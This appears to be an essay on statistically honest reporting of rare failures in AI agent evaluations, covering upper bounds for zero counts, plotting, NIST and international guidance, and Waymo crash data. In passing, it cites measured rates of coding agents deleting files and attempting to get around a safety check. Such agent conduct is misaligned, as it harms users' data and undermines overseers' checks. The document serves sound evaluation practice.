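An evaluator who sees no failures in 16 runs can report "none observed in 16 runs, rate below 31%." Writing that the rate "fell to zero" would claim a change in the agent that the evaluator hasn't shown. The data are also consistent with a failure rate on the longest tasks about 60 times the rate observed on the shortest. The equal-size comparison belongs beside any reported trend because it shows, without a formula, how often a sample this small would contain no failures even if the failure rate hadn't changed.

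The line about the worst loss compares the worst of 2,000 runs with the worst of 16. Rates above a fixed threshold should come first, because more trials make a rate more precise but don't tend to raise it. If the evaluator still wants to report the worst losses, they need sample sizes and a fair comparison:

> The worst loss was 2,300 files in 2,000 runs of the shortest tasks and 30 files in 16 runs of the longest. In random samples of four of the shortest tasks, the median worst loss was 12 files.

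At equal sample sizes, the longest tasks look worse than the shortest, although one loss of 30 files is weak evidence of a difference.

The report should also say when the evaluator chose the bins and the threshold:

> The evaluator fixed the four ranges of task length and the threshold of 100 files before the first run.

If the threshold had been 20 files, the loss of 30 would have counted as severe, and the observed rate for the longest tasks would have been at least 6% instead of zero. An evaluator who changes a threshold or boundary after seeing the results should say so and also report the results under the original plan.

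The 99.9% quantile should come out altogether:

> The sample is too small to estimate the 99.9% quantile of file loss on tasks over four hours.

The 30 files in the original line are the largest loss in 16 runs. A distribution-free upper bound on that quantile needs nearly 3,000 independent trials, and the maximum of about eight independent trials can bound only roughly the 69% quantile. OpenAI similarly acknowledges the limits of its simulated deployments, which it describes as suited to "non-tail risks".

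The next line presents a modelled estimate as if it were a measured limit. The evaluator used partial pooling, with a prior that has a mean of 0.5% and the weight of 200 trials. Adding eight effective trials without a failure gives 1/208, or 0.48%. A better line would be:

> If long tasks fail about as often as short ones, the modelled estimate of the severe failure rate over four hours is 0.48%. This estimate comes almost entirely from that assumption.

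A reader who doubts the assumption can then ignore the estimate and use the 31% bound. The last line, "does not occur", has no support at all, and the evaluator could replace it with the test that would settle the question:

> These results do not show whether the agent is safer on long tasks. If about 300 independent tasks longer than four hours produced no severe run, the upper bound would fall to 1%.

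### Drawing the plot

A plot of the same table should put the bins along the bottom and the failure rate on a logarithmic vertical axis, perhaps from 0.1% to 100%. On a linear axis tall enough for the 31% bound, a rate of 0.5% would look the same as zero. A logarithmic axis also makes it easier to compare rates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

Zero has no position on a logarithmic axis, so some plotting programs drop zero counts. Some analysts add a small constant to keep them, which puts an invented rate on the chart. A short horizontal mark at the upper bound, with an arrow pointing down, is better because it shows that the true rate could be anywhere below the mark. For the two bins with failures, a dot shows the observed rate and a bar runs up to the same kind of bound as in the table.

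Trial counts, such as "16 runs, 4 tasks", should go directly under each bin because readers often copy a chart without its caption. No line should join the dots to the arrows, because it would recreate the false decline, or create a false increase if it ran through the upper bounds.

The chart should show thin bins in a paler colour, not omit them. If the evaluator left out tasks over four hours, many readers would assume that the rate of 0.5% continued, and few would notice that the evaluator had hardly tested those tasks. The evaluator should set the rule for marking a bin as thin in advance. One reasonable rule is an effective sample size below 59, which is too small to put the upper bound below 5% even with no failures. Both bins over an hour would then be pale. Modelled estimates need a different symbol and a label that names the main assumption.

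### What the guidance asks for

Guidance on AI evaluations supports parts of this approach but contains little about failures that testers look for and don't find. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, released in January 2026. The draft offers voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It deals mainly with what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

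Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of the draft's recommendations, including that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results would let readers see whether failures come from a few tasks. The draft lists measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice, because "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". It also discusses how many trials to run per test item, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

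The Princeton researchers ask NIST to recommend, in the section on statistical analysis, that evaluators report "worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity", which suggests that the draft didn't already do so. They also want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of the same task, and to treat releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. In their tests on simulated customer service, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which final accuracy scores would have hidden.

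Reporting severity is clearly better than reporting a single accuracy score. But the comment doesn't recommend reporting an upper bound when no failures occur, and reporting the worst outcome without the number of trials would make the smallest evaluation look safest. The researchers run each task five times, which is enough to show that an agent is inconsistent but too few to tell us much about rare failures on any one task. Five runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 45% on that task's failure rate.

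In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The Network asks evaluators for "a precise and operational definition for what is being measured" and for a number of trials that can "balance statistical power against budget constraints". It also asks them to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, although such a sample would contain few rare failures, if any.

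The guide excludes the interpretation of results, red teaming, agent evaluations and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A rare failure rate is a propensity, so the guide doesn't cover how to estimate one or how to word a claim about it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. According to the Network's guide, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". External validity means that test results hold in real conditions. All three would be hard to judge if a report claimed "zero severe failures" without giving the number of trials or describing the inputs. However, these requirements alone don't set a minimum number of trials or prescribe wording for a zero count.

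NIST published two further drafts in 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), AI 200-2 describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, and NIST (2026) opened it for comment from 7 August to 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the other draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February. SI stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Neither draft is specifically about reporting rare failures, so for now evaluators have to set most of these rules themselves.

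### System cards and Waymo's crash data

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, publishes rare-event data in more detail than most AI system cards do. It reports crashes per million miles for five areas and several levels of severity, from any reported injury to serious injury or death, and compares them with estimated rates for human drivers. Its data to June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than expected from the human rates, a difference of 55, which implies that its vehicles were involved in three.

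The published rates and mileages are enough for a reader to calculate the expected counts and upper bounds in this table.

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.05 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.39 | 32 | 0.08 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.04 |
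| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

Waymo reports the same rate for the last three areas, 0.00, or 100% below human drivers, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. If Waymo vehicles had serious crashes as often as human drivers do, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20,000 in Los Angeles, about 3% in Austin and about 15% in Atlanta. Atlanta's upper bound is higher than the human rate, so its zero alone doesn't show an improvement. Waymo's charts include 95% confidence intervals, but a reader who looks only at the headline rates would miss the difference in evidence.

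Waymo has handled Atlanta more carefully elsewhere. In September 2025, it reported no crashes there but made no comparison with human drivers "due to limited miles" (Waymo, 2025). When it first made the comparison in June 2026, it said a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had none, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The expected count helps readers see that zero is not surprising when only 1.2 crashes were expected.

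A sample can also be large enough for one level of severity and too small for another. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 56 crashes with a reported injury over Waymo's latest reported mileage, while Waymo had about seven. That is strong evidence of a reduction in injury crashes, but it doesn't measure how much serious crashes fell. Waymo still lacks the mileage to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

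A crash rate depends as much on the definition of a crash as on the mileage. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months because they count any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. A count of zero serious crashes could therefore rise later even if there are no more crashes.

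OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, also divide coding-agent failures by severity. The Astra card gives the number of coding tasks, but not the number of trials beside its 0.0% for attempts to get around a safety check. Waymo also reports a zero, 0.00 for Atlanta, but it publishes the mileage, so readers can see how weak the evidence is.

The cards also measure exposure differently. A rate per task gives a five-minute task the same weight as a five-hour one. If a new model takes on tasks twice as long as the old one did and its failure rate per task rises by 50%, its failure rate per hour falls by 25%. No single unit is as natural for software as the mile is for cars, so developers could report failures per task and per hour of agent work, or per tool call.

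Waymo's charts would be a poor model in one respect, because they leave out cities with too few miles for statistical comparisons. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to Clubic, and the charts cover five areas. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's article that aggregate safety dashboards can act as publicity that plays down unusual incidents. Listing the remaining cities with their mileages and crash counts, even without a comparison, would partly answer that criticism.

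Outsiders can check Waymo's figures more easily than those in most system cards because operators must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes the report numbers behind each category. Its analysis also follows the RAVE checklist, a set of research practices for studying automated vehicle safety that is becoming an international standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The same study found a 4% higher crash rate in Austin, as Clubic reports. That difference could easily be noise if Austin contributed only a small share of the 50 million miles studied.

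### Cost, secrecy and other objections

Most of the table adds almost no expense, because anyone who has calculated a failure rate already has the counts. Running more trials can be expensive, especially for long tasks. Timing a skilled person on 300 tasks of over four hours each would take at least 1,200 hours. The International Network notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice. But an evaluator who runs a cheap evaluation and reports a bound of 31% is still being honest, and the bound helps a developer decide whether more testing is worth the money.

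Having more bins also makes it more likely that at least one bound is too low by chance. A report on five kinds of failure in four bins would contain 20 upper bounds at 95% confidence, and on average up to one of them could be too low. To be 95% confident that all four bounds in the example table hold at once, the evaluator would have to raise the bound for the longest tasks from 31% to 42%. The evaluator needs this adjustment to claim that every bin is safe, but not to make a single claim about a bin chosen in advance. The evaluator should state how many comparisons they made and treat any surprising result from a comparison not chosen in advance as a reason to run a new test.

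Developers have better reason to worry about publishing sensitive detail. Transcripts of a model explaining how to make a poison could help someone make it, and published test questions can end up in training data. Developers can keep questions private and still report useful results. The company Scale AI developed the DualChem benchmark with NIST's AI centre. Its 600 chemistry questions are private, but Scale has reported results for roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Counts, denominators and definitions seldom help an attacker much. The success rate of a particular prompt might, because someone who knows that it works 1% of the time also knows that 300 attempts will probably be enough. Developers can publish rates for whole categories instead and let an independent evaluator check the prompts and transcripts.

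Wide bounds can also hide a real improvement. Suppose an update cuts a failure rate from 2% to 0.2%, and the evaluator runs each version 100 times. A typical result is two failures before the update and none after, with upper bounds of 6.2% and 3.0%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the data can't confirm the tenfold improvement. A report that gave only the bounds could lead a developer to abandon a useful fix. The evaluator should give both counts, say that the test was too small to detect even a large improvement, and look for a change in milder failures that are common enough to measure.

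Readers can also miss an improvement if they check only whether two confidence intervals overlap. With 24 failures in 2,000 independent trials before an update and 10 in 2,000 after it, the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are 0.77% to 1.78% and 0.24% to 0.92%. These intervals overlap, but a direct comparison of the two failure rates gives a p-value of about 0.02. A report that claims or denies an improvement should therefore include a confidence interval for the change in failure rate.
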